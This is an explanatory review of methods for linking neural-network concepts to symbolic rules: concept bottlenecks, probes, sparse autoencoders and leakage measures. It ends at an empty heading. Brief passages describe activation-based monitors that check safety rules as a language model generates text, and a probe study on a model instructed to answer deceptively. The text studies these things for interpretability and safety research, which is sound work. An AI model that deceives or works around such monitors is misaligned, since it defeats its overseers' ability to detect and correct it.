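# Linking learned concepts to symbolic rules to make neural networks transparent and controllable

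## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic systems, which reason from explicit facts and rules. To make neural networks easier to understand and control, some researchers in this field look inside them for properties that a person can name, such as "red light" or "making a threat", and tie those properties to logical rules that a person can read and change. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the usual reason for combining the two kinds of system. Neural networks handle noisy and partial data well but often lack explicit reasoning and interpretability. Symbolic systems reason soundly but fail when information is incomplete and become computationally intractable in complex settings.

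A neural network takes in an input, such as a photograph, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer produces an output such as "stop" or "go". Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs on example data come closer to the right ones. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are called activations. In language models with seven or eight billion weights, each layer typically produces 3,000 to 8,000 activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of one, according to *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026).

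Nobody assigns a meaning to these numbers in advance. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, gives several reasons why deep networks are hard to explain. What a network has learned is spread over many weights. Its layers compose many nonlinear steps, so a small change in one place can have complicated effects elsewhere. Networks also pick up correlations that predict the right answer but mean nothing to the people who rely on the model. An explanation of such a network can look plausible and still be wrong.

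Neural networks are about as hard to correct as they are to interpret. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) point out in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* that someone who finds a fault can generally only retrain the network. That usually means collecting more data and hoping the fault disappears, and retraining commonly erases things the network had learned before. The explanation that exposed the fault does little directly to help remove it.

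### A car that has to stop

A concept, in this literature, is a property that a person can name and that a model represents by a number or a vector (a list of numbers). A rule is an explicit logical statement over concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use an example that simplifies a real collection of dashcam images: a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. In logical notation the rule is

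(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop

where ∨ means "or" and the double arrow means that the car stops in exactly those cases and no others.

Applying the rule requires detecting pedestrians in the camera's pixels, and in practice nobody can define a pedestrian by hand in terms of pixels. The model therefore uses a neural network, the concept extractor, to map the image to concept values. An inference layer then derives the action from those values and the rule. Suppose the extractor gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability that the car should stop is 0.92.

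A passenger who asks why the car stopped can see that the red-light value determined the decision. An engineer who sees from the image that the red light is really a shop sign can set that value to 0, which lowers the probability of stopping to 0.2. Researchers call this kind of replacement an intervention. Such explanations and corrections aren't possible in an ordinary network that goes straight from pixels to "stop", because none of its numbers is labelled "red light".

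### Where the idea comes from

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were already transparent in this sense. MYCIN, an early medical program, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. But the symbols in these programs were connected to the world only in the minds of their programmers. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, going from one meaningless string to the next without ever learning what any of them means. The link between a symbol and the thing it stands for is called its grounding.

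Harnad's remedy was a hybrid in which a neural network would learn to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input, and symbols would then combine the two names: "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description alone. The car's extractor and inference layer divide the work in much the same way, but Harnad did not want a separate symbolic module. He wanted the symbols to develop from perception, bottom up. In the traffic example, a person writes the rule first, including the names, and training then has to find something in the images for the names to refer to.

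Working systems appeared at the same time. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, started with roughly correct rules for recognising splice junctions, the places in a gene where a cell cuts and rejoins the copied message. They translated the rules into a network and used training examples to correct it. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules from the trained networks that came close to the networks' accuracy. In further tests in molecular biology, Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, found that their networks classified new examples better than a wide variety of other learning systems and techniques proposed by biologists. The full cycle of inserting rules, training the network and extracting rules therefore existed by the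 early 1990s. However, these networks started with an advantage because their structure copied that of the original rules.

For years afterwards this remained a niche that drew less attention than the results of plain deep learning. Around 2018 researchers found practical ways to connect logic to the training of deep networks. Two examples from 2018 are DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, and the Semantic Loss, which turns a rule into a penalty during training. Stan and colleagues report that the number of studies grew faster after 2020.

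### The argument and its conditions

The case for linking concepts to rules runs in four steps.

1. A neural network can represent concepts that people use.
2. Rules over those concepts can express how a decision comes about.
3. Someone who reads the rules and the concept values can therefore understand the decision. This is the promised transparency.
4. Someone who changes a concept value or a rule can change the decision in a predictable way. This is the promised control.

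The first step is an empirical claim that remains unsettled. Marconato and colleagues write that it is "fundamentally unclear" how, and even whether, such concepts arise in neural networks. The step to transparency also needs qualifying because, as Stan and colleagues stress, logical form alone does not make a rule readable. Readability depends on how many conditions the rule contains, how they are arranged and named, and whether the names belong to the reader's own field.

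A system can also be controllable without being transparent, so a demonstration of control is not evidence of transparency. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between people and models as a two-way channel, with explanations coming out and guidance going in. Its example of a lopsided channel is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. A mathematician can feed it new lemmas (intermediate results), and the proof checker Lean guarantees that a finished proof is correct, but AlphaProof doesn't explain why it proposed a particular lemma, so the search that produced the proof remains opaque.

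The argument holds only if the concepts are correctly grounded, meaning that each is active exactly when the thing it names is present. A model can give the right answers without correct grounding. For example, it can obey the traffic rule and stop at all the right moments while its "red light" concept responds to pedestrians. This failure is known as a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues conclude that readable explanations and the reuse of concepts in new tasks both depend on grounding.

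The set of concepts must also be sufficient. A car with concepts only for pedestrians and red lights has no concept for a fallen tree blocking the road. Either it drives into the tree, or training makes the values of its existing concepts also encode the missing information, which researchers call leakage.

The output has to depend on the concepts and rules that the reader sees. Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it, and Harnad applied this distinction to machines. A thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", yet it contains no such rule. In the same way, a rule for the car could match a network's decisions on every test image but play no part in producing them. Editing that rule would not change the car's behaviour, and the rule might fail to match the network's decision on the next image.

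*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) adds that whoever writes a rule must capture what they want in the formal statement, because any guarantee holds only relative to that statement. A car that brakes for every visible pedestrian, including those walking along the pavement, complies with the traffic rule but does not behave as the rule's writer intended.

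### Three ways to attach a rule

How much a rule can promise depends on where it sits.

**The prediction is computed through the rule.** This is the car with an inference layer. In the probabilistic form of this approach, an action that contradicts the rule, given the concept values, has a probability of exactly zero. This holds for every image, however unlike the training data, but it depends on the concept values, so if the extractor misses a pedestrian, the car drives on without violating the rule. The trace from concepts to action is faithful to the logical part of the computation, but Marra and colleagues caution that it does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. Exact calculation can also be slow, because it may have to add up the probabilities of all combinations of concept values. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations and thirty have more than a billion, although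 clever encodings can often shrink the sum.

**Training penalises the network when its outputs conflict with the rule**, and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. After training, the network can run without the rule at its ordinary speed. This method makes the network tend to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will. Marconato and colleagues note that the network may still produce forbidden outputs unless the penalty has fallen to exactly zero, and that even zero penalty on the training data might not carry over to new data. Marra and colleagues also distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Because the rule plays no part in the trained network's decisions, there is also no trace of it for a user to inspect.

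**The rule describes or monitors a network that runs without it.** One version fits rules to the behaviour of a finished network to summarise it for people. Another checks rules while the network runs. Rozenfeld and colleagues detect concepts in a language model's activations and check rules over them as the model generates text. One rule against phishing, for example, calls for a refusal if the model is creating content that directs someone to click a link, grant access or give up personal information. This approach suits existing models, and people can change a rule without retraining the model. It does not guarantee that the network decides by the rule. A monitor that can halt the model or replace its answer controls what the system outputs, to the extent that its detectors work, but it does not change how the network reasons.

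The three can follow one another in a single project. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez read concepts from a finished network with probes, small classifiers that they train on its activations. The network's behaviour stays the same until a user picks a rule and trains the network further to satisfy it. The rule then serves as a penalty in training instead of a description.

Stan and colleagues sort 273 studies similarly. In 79 of them, researchers extract rules after training, in 71 they inject rules during training, and in 123 they build neural and symbolic parts together from the start. These groups only roughly match the three ways, because their "injection" group also includes rules built into a network's architecture.

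### Disagreement over logic

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, computer scientists at City, University of London, make the strongest claim for logic. They want it to be the common language in which users question a network and tell it to change. They consider ordinary language too informal and ambiguous for this, so they think a language model's readable input and output are not enough. A logical statement is precise, and one can measure how far a network satisfies it. They also insist that the logic should refer to objects, shapes and colours, because a formula over pixel values would be exact but useless. They tested the proposal on an image classifier and on the fairness of decisions about people.

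Much of the proposal rests on assumptions that the researchers state openly, among them that concepts in the form of logical predicates are fundamental to neural networks and that symbolic representation is crucial for explaining and aligning them. They concede that writing queries in logic is not easy, and they ask readers to accept logic as an approximation of what goes on in a network. They also conjecture, without proof, that only symbolic reasoning can extrapolate beyond what a network generalises to. The argument for precision seems sound as far as it goes, but a precise statement can still describe the wrong thing if its concepts are badly grounded.

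Mechanistic interpretability is a different approach to the same problem. If researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network and find the parts responsible for its behaviour, they may not need to add a layer of logic. This approach is attractive because it studies the computation the network actually performs and does not require anyone to choose the concepts beforehand. However, Rozenfeld and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in activations without labels, are expensive to train and may never find the particular concept that a safety policy needs.

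The two programmes are partly complementary. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents rule extraction as a further step, in which researchers translate what they found inside a network into executable logic. Marra and colleagues want to use reverse engineering to explain the neural computation that produces the symbols, which the rules leave unexplained. Reverse engineering may be enough for someone who only wants to understand a network, but forbidding an action still requires writing down the prohibition.

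The more radical doubt is that rules cannot capture what networks learn. Neural networks displaced hand-written rules in vision, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recalls in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that perception was the hard part when researchers tried to do everything with explicit facts and rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) surveyed 191 neuro-symbolic studies and found the gains in explainability "less evident than imagined". They placed 74 of the systems in their lowest class, where the decision and the link between network and logic are both mostly unreadable. Another 110 fell in the next class, where both are partly readable, and only seven ranked higher. Their standard is strict. They put one system with fully explicit rules in the lowest class because a neural network supplied its concepts, and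 the car would be marked down for the same reason.

A defender can answer Hinton's point by leaving perception to the network, as Harnad did, and applying the rules only to the concepts. The remaining doubt is whether the concepts that people can name capture enough of what the network has learned from the pixels.

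## How a network comes to represent concepts

A researcher who wants a network to have a "red light" concept can train the network to represent it or look for it in an existing network. Training requires labelled examples, which are expensive when people label them and less reliable when other models do. Searching an existing network is cheaper, but the network may have learned nothing that matches the concept, or may have learned the concept but not use it to make decisions.

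### Training on labelled concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the concept extractor g turns an input x into k concept values, and the inference layer f predicts the output from those values alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The car in the traffic example works this way, except that a person wrote its f as a rule. In most concept bottleneck models, f is a small network or a single layer of weights, and training adjusts it like the rest of the model.

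Early versions of the design lost out to ordinary networks, which soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with a simple recipe. They took a standard image network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and penalised the network in training when a unit's value differed from the concept's label. They compared three ways of training:

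- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the output from the true concept labels. In use, f receives g's imperfect predictions, which it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising (error in the output) + λ × (error in the concepts). A small λ lets training bend the concepts away from their labels when that improves the output. At λ = 0 nothing ties the units to their names, and the model is an ordinary network.

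One test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. The joint model got the species wrong in 19.9% of test photographs and the sequential model in 24.3%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The other test used 36,369 knee X-rays graded by radiologists for arthritis, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in this test, where the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models and 0.441 for the ordinary network. The sequential model also matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data.

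The X-ray result is less surprising than it looks, because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues also worked out an idealised case in which a bottleneck should help. Suppose that the concepts and the output are both noisy linear functions of d input numbers. With a lot of training data, the error that remains beyond the unavoidable noise satisfies

(bottleneck's excess error) / (ordinary model's excess error) ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

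where σ_Y² is the noise in the output labels and σ_C² the noise in the concept labels. With ten concepts, 1,000 input numbers and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the output labels, the ratio is at most 0.1. Few, clean concepts make learning easier, at least when the concepts are sufficient for the task.

Getting clean labels is the main difficulty. The bird data needs about 1.3 million labels, one for each attribute of each photograph. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". The extractors predicted the cleaned labels with an error of only about 3%, but these labels describe the species, not the individual photograph. A model could therefore score well by recognising a crow and filling in what crows usually look like.

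There is some evidence that concept labels help a network use the right parts of an image. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network had an error of 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species.

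### A vector for each concept

A single number per concept leaves little room for anything the concept list omits. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave every concept a vector instead. From the input, their network computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The output stage receives the mixture

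c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

If p is 0.9 for "red light", the mixture is 90% "present" vector and 10% "absent" vector. The person reading the explanation sees p. Training uses the concept labels to keep p accurate.

Representing each concept as a vector instead of a single number removes most of the accuracy penalty. On one synthetic task, the vectors were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than single-number bottlenecks. On celebrity photographs with labels for only six concepts, the vector model was about five points more accurate than an ordinary network trained without concepts.

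The celebrity task also shows that the gain comes from extra information in the vectors. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so their truth values alone cannot distinguish all 256 classes in the task. The rest of the information must come from the vectors, which the network computes from each image. Two photographs can therefore have the same p for every concept and still get different outputs, and the explanation would not show why.

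Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard the richer content as a strength. They trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, and a simple classifier could then predict the other 84 from its concept vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the vectors are more interpretable than those of a rival design, which reached 91.8%. But it also means that a vector labelled "has white wings" can carry information about beaks and tails, which is a form of leakage. This leakage may be acceptable to someone who wants an accurate model with concepts attached, but it defeats much of the bottleneck's purpose for someone who wants the concept values to account for the decision.

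### Reading concepts from a finished network

A probe finds a concept in a network that nobody trained to have it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe the usual procedure for language models. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on each, and records the activations h at one layer for the last token. Then she fits a logistic regression,

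p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and p rises as h moves along it. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, with at most 1,024 training examples each. The network itself stays as it was, which makes probes by far the cheapest way to get a concept that one already has in mind.

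The drawback is that the network may not have learned the concept well. When Koh and colleagues trained probes on their ordinary bird network, the probes got attributes wrong 9% of the time, three times as often as the bottleneck models. On the knee X-rays, the probes' concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for a bottleneck model.

A concept activation vector is a probe's direction, used to test whether a concept mattered to a network's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the vector and the test, called TCAV, and stressed that users can define a concept after training by supplying examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" mattered when the network scored a picture as "doctor".

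To answer it, the user trains a linear classifier to separate activations for pictures of women from activations for other pictures, and takes the direction v that points to the "woman" side. The sensitivity for one picture is how fast the "doctor" score would change if the picture's activations moved slightly along v. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of the test that averages this sensitivity over all pictures that the network classifies as doctors. It then uses a t-test to check whether the result differs from what random pictures would give in place of the concept examples.

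TCAV therefore measures something about the output, which a plain probe does not. It still depends on v representing the concept the user intends. If most of the women in the examples have long hair, v may partly represent long hair. Koh and colleagues also object that, for any concept recovered after training, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes, even when a direction predicts the concept well.

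### Concepts that are present but unused

A probe with high accuracy shows that the concept can be recovered from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons why this is weak evidence of how the network works. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept, as word frequency does with part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also score well by exploiting noise. Finally, the later layers may ignore the information.

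Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the last of these in a vision transformer that had learned to count from one to ten squares and rectangles without error. The network divides the image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector that it uses to produce its answer. At each layer, Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the total count from a single object's vector. They also copied an object's vector from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2.

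In the last layers, probes on the object vectors recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, copying them changed the answer, although probes recovered the count only poorly. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the last layers the network has already moved the count into the summary vector and no longer uses the object vectors. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but all the tests used one small network and artificial pictures.

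Language models can also fail to use information they represent. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of these cases, 37 times the chance rate.

A monitor that looks for "making a threat" only has to recognise threats, but a rule meant to explain a network's decision must use concepts that helped produce it. Testing whether a concept did so requires changing the activations that represent it and checking whether the output changes.

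### Features found without labels

All the methods so far start with a concept that somebody has named. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained to find whatever regularities the activations contain. The idea is that a network can represent more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Since only a few features are active at a time, it should be possible to separate them.

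The autoencoder is a second, small network with an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, in which ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the activations as a sum of directions, one for each non-zero entry of z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + β·‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, the sum of the entries of z, pushes most of those entries to zero. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The networks expanded 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, and each training run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

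The features come without names, so researchers commonly name each one by giving a language model the texts that activate the feature most and asking what those texts have in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, doubt that every feature has a meaning of this kind. They looked at which output words each feature makes more likely. Some features have an obvious theme, such as one that promotes "ice", "chilled" and "refrigeration", but by their criteria only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promoted a coherent group of words. The figure is rough because they set the cut-offs partly by inspection. They argue that other features may serve other functions, such as directing attention in the next layer.

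The training objective does not refer to "red light" or "making a threat", so the concept a person wants may be missing, as Rozenfeld and colleagues warned, or spread over several features. Finding out requires labelled examples, and anyone who has those can train an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two options on 113 questions. For each question, they trained a probe on the features that differed most between positive and negative examples, then used validation data to choose between this probe and conventional ones. The feature-based probes beat the conventional ones on 14 questions, and including them among the options slightly lowered average performance on new data. They also did not help when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, although Kantamneni and colleagues had expected an advantage there.

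When nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for, it is hard to tell whether the features an autoencoder finds are real. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two settings, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a decent reconstruction. However, the best one recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of which were the most frequent features.

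Researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some weights fixed at random values or kept close to random starting points. They ran the comparison on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. The restricted versions scored nearly as well as the normal ones on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). The strongest of the restricted versions could still learn a little, so the result doesn't prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing. But it does mean that the usual scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

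Autoencoders can still help to analyze a probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in a version of Gemma told to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the autoencoder's features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features on both lists changed the answer on up to 27% of statements, whereas removing the same number found only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for features on both lists and 8.5% for those only on the probe's list. Even so, a probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of the activations drive the answer.

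### Concepts labelled by other models

Since about 2023, many researchers have replaced human labellers with other models. A language model receives the class names and lists visual properties that might distinguish them. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then labels the training images. CLIP, the most common choice, turns the image and a phrase such as "black wings" into two vectors, and the similarity between them serves as the concept value. Other models answer a yes-or-no question about each concept or draw a box around it. The researcher then trains a concept bottleneck on these labels, with almost no human effort.

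In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked such labels against human ones on three datasets. On the bird photographs, Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a description, had a precision of 97% (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 90% (the share of the true concepts that it found). CLIP's figures were 53% and 58%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the best labeller was LLaVA, which answers questions about images, with 69% and 67%. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn coloured objects, no labeller did well, and CLIP's precision and recall were both around 30%. Debole and colleagues suspect that these pictures look too different from the labellers' training data. They note that larger models might do better. Much stronger models have appeared since.

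They then trained bottleneck models on the labels. The table first gives the F1 score of the final output, which combines precision and recall. It then gives the AUC for the concepts, which is the probability that an image with a concept gets a higher value for that concept than an image without it.

| Who labelled the concepts | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
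| CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

On the birds, the model with CLIP's labels named species almost as well as the one with human labels, but its concepts were far worse. Many of these AUC scores are oddly far below 0.5, which random guessing should give, so I would not rely on their exact values. But the gap to the human-labelled models is too large to be an artifact of the measure.

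This happens because the names play no part in the computation. The output stage needs k numbers that differ consistently between the classes, and it works equally well whether or not the number called "black wings" has anything to do with wings. A model can be wrong about who is wearing a necktie and still use its "necktie" value to separate men from women. Accuracy on the final task is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the concepts are.

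In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts for ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with terms from Roman law. The bottleneck models still classified more than 85% of the images correctly.

This happens because g and f are both linear in several popular designs. g multiplies the image's vector v by a matrix W_c to get the concept values, and f multiplies these by another matrix W_f. The output is W_f·W_c·v, which is the same as multiplying v by a single matrix W. If there are enough concepts, f can undo whatever g did, and the model is equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier whose intermediate values are labeled with concept names.

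Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside g so that the two matrices no longer merge. With random strings as concepts, accuracy on ImageNet100 then fell by about 25 points. That is an improvement, but the model still reached roughly 60% with meaningless concepts, where guessing would get 1%. The nonlinear step also reduced accuracy somewhat with sensible concepts. Training the model to imitate a linear classifier without a bottleneck raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, still short of that classifier's 91.3%.

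They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, the check takes the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the shares. The entropy is low when a few concepts dominate and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 shares are equal. On ImageNet100, the sensible concepts scored 3.66, the Roman law terms 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. The check separated good lists from absurd ones less clearly on the bird images, where the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31 and the legal terms 4.49. It also cannot show whether any particular label is correct.

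Another approach is to find the concepts before naming them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) extracted 3,000 directions from an image network's activations and trained a classifier that used an average of 21 of them per image. The classifier reached 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for the original network. A bottleneck with CLIP-based concepts reached 78.1% but used more than 4,000 concepts per image, too many for a person to read.

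In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) choose the concepts for a task from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They first train an opaque classifier, the teacher. In each round, they find the inputs on which the current features reproduce the teacher's output worst, identify the parts of those inputs that the teacher relies on but the current features do not capture, and add the feature that best explains the remaining difference. On five of six image datasets, this method needed 16 to 60 times fewer features than a linear classifier over all the autoencoder's features. On the sixth, a set of skin-lesion images, it still needed about half of the active features. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles by topic, 94 features gave the same 90.4% accuracy as 31,477.

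A few dozen features are few enough for a person to check, as Stammer and colleagues recommend, and the automatic descriptions need checking. To test these descriptions on text, they had one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description how strongly the feature would respond to new documents. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.47 on the news articles and 0.53 on medical abstracts, so the descriptions captured part of what the features respond to but missed a good deal.

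Stammer and colleagues also note that their method selects features for agreeing with the teacher, even if the teacher is wrong. If the teacher relies on a misleading cue, the bottleneck will reproduce it. They expect people to notice such a cue more easily in a short list of named concepts, but they have not yet tested this.

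## Concepts that carry more information than their names say

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't mention. This can happen because the output stage receives a number, which can distinguish far more cases than "present" and "absent". For example, a value of 0.73 for "red light" looks like a 73% probability that the image shows a red light. But if red lights tend to get 0.73 on wet roads and 0.98 on dry roads, an output stage that reacts to the difference is using the state of the road.

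### Why training produces it

The car example changes if the output stage is trained instead of fixed as a rule. Two images show neither a pedestrian nor a red light, but in the second a fallen tree blocks the road. Their true concepts are identical, so an output stage that received only true concepts would have to give the same output for both. The extractor, however, might give "red light" a value of 0.02 in the first image and 0.30 in the second. Both values are below 0.5, so both count as correct predictions of "no red light". The output stage can learn to stop the car whenever the value exceeds 0.15, so the car drives on in the first case and stops for the tree in the second.

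Joint training, where λ weights the concept error against the output error, favours this solution. Suppose each error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and a tree blocks the road in one in ten of the images without pedestrians or red lights. With clean concept values, the output stage minimises its average error on these images by giving "stop" a probability of 0.1 every time, which leaves an error of 0.325. With the tree encoded in the red-light value, that error can fall almost to zero. The average concept error rises by 0.034, so the weighted total still falls for any λ below about 9.7.

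Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell whether at least two of three numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for the signs of only two of them. A network given the true signs of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained concept model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent.

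According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), researchers first demonstrated leakage in joint training and only later in sequential training, which fits the extractor first. For the later demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues trained an extractor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept values. Since both concepts were false for every image, the second network should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

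The extra information arises because a classifier's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. The probability therefore reflects the position of every image, including the sevens. In this experiment, the "is a 4" values had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, although nothing in the extractor's training rewarded this. Position along that direction was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

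### Measuring leakage

The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty, or entropy H, about B. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the output label, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted concept values. For the car's images without pedestrians or red lights, the first term is 0.325 and the second is close to zero, so the leakage is about 0.325, the same amount by which the output error fell. To estimate it, one trains one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from c and ĉ together, and compares their errors. Makonnen and colleagues tested this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly fell when they reduced it, but they varied with the type of classifier and occasionally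 came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score each concept separately:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

The score is positive when a predicted concept carries more information about the output than the true concept does. A companion score, ICL, compares how much information the predicted concepts carry about one another with how much the true ones do. One weakness of the subtraction is that gains and losses can cancel. For example, a "red light" value that misses many red lights but also encodes many trees could score zero.

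The leakage scores detect differences between models that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that predicted every concept and label correctly on pictures of coloured shapes. When they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model still predicted every label correctly, while the second model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

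Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear output stage for a task that is not linear in the concepts increased it in seven of nine. The second result is awkward because designers often choose a linear output stage so that people can read its weights. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

Debole and colleagues use a test that needs no entropy estimates. They rank the concepts by how strongly each concept's true labels correlate with the output. They then train pairs of simple classifiers, first on the least correlated concept, then on the two least correlated, and so on. One classifier in each pair gets the true labels and the other gets the predicted values. If the classifier trained on predicted values does better, those values carry information that the concepts should lack. In one of their examples, a "young" concept encodes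 the name of a basketball team, which helps to classify a celebrity as male.

### Is there a bottleneck at all?

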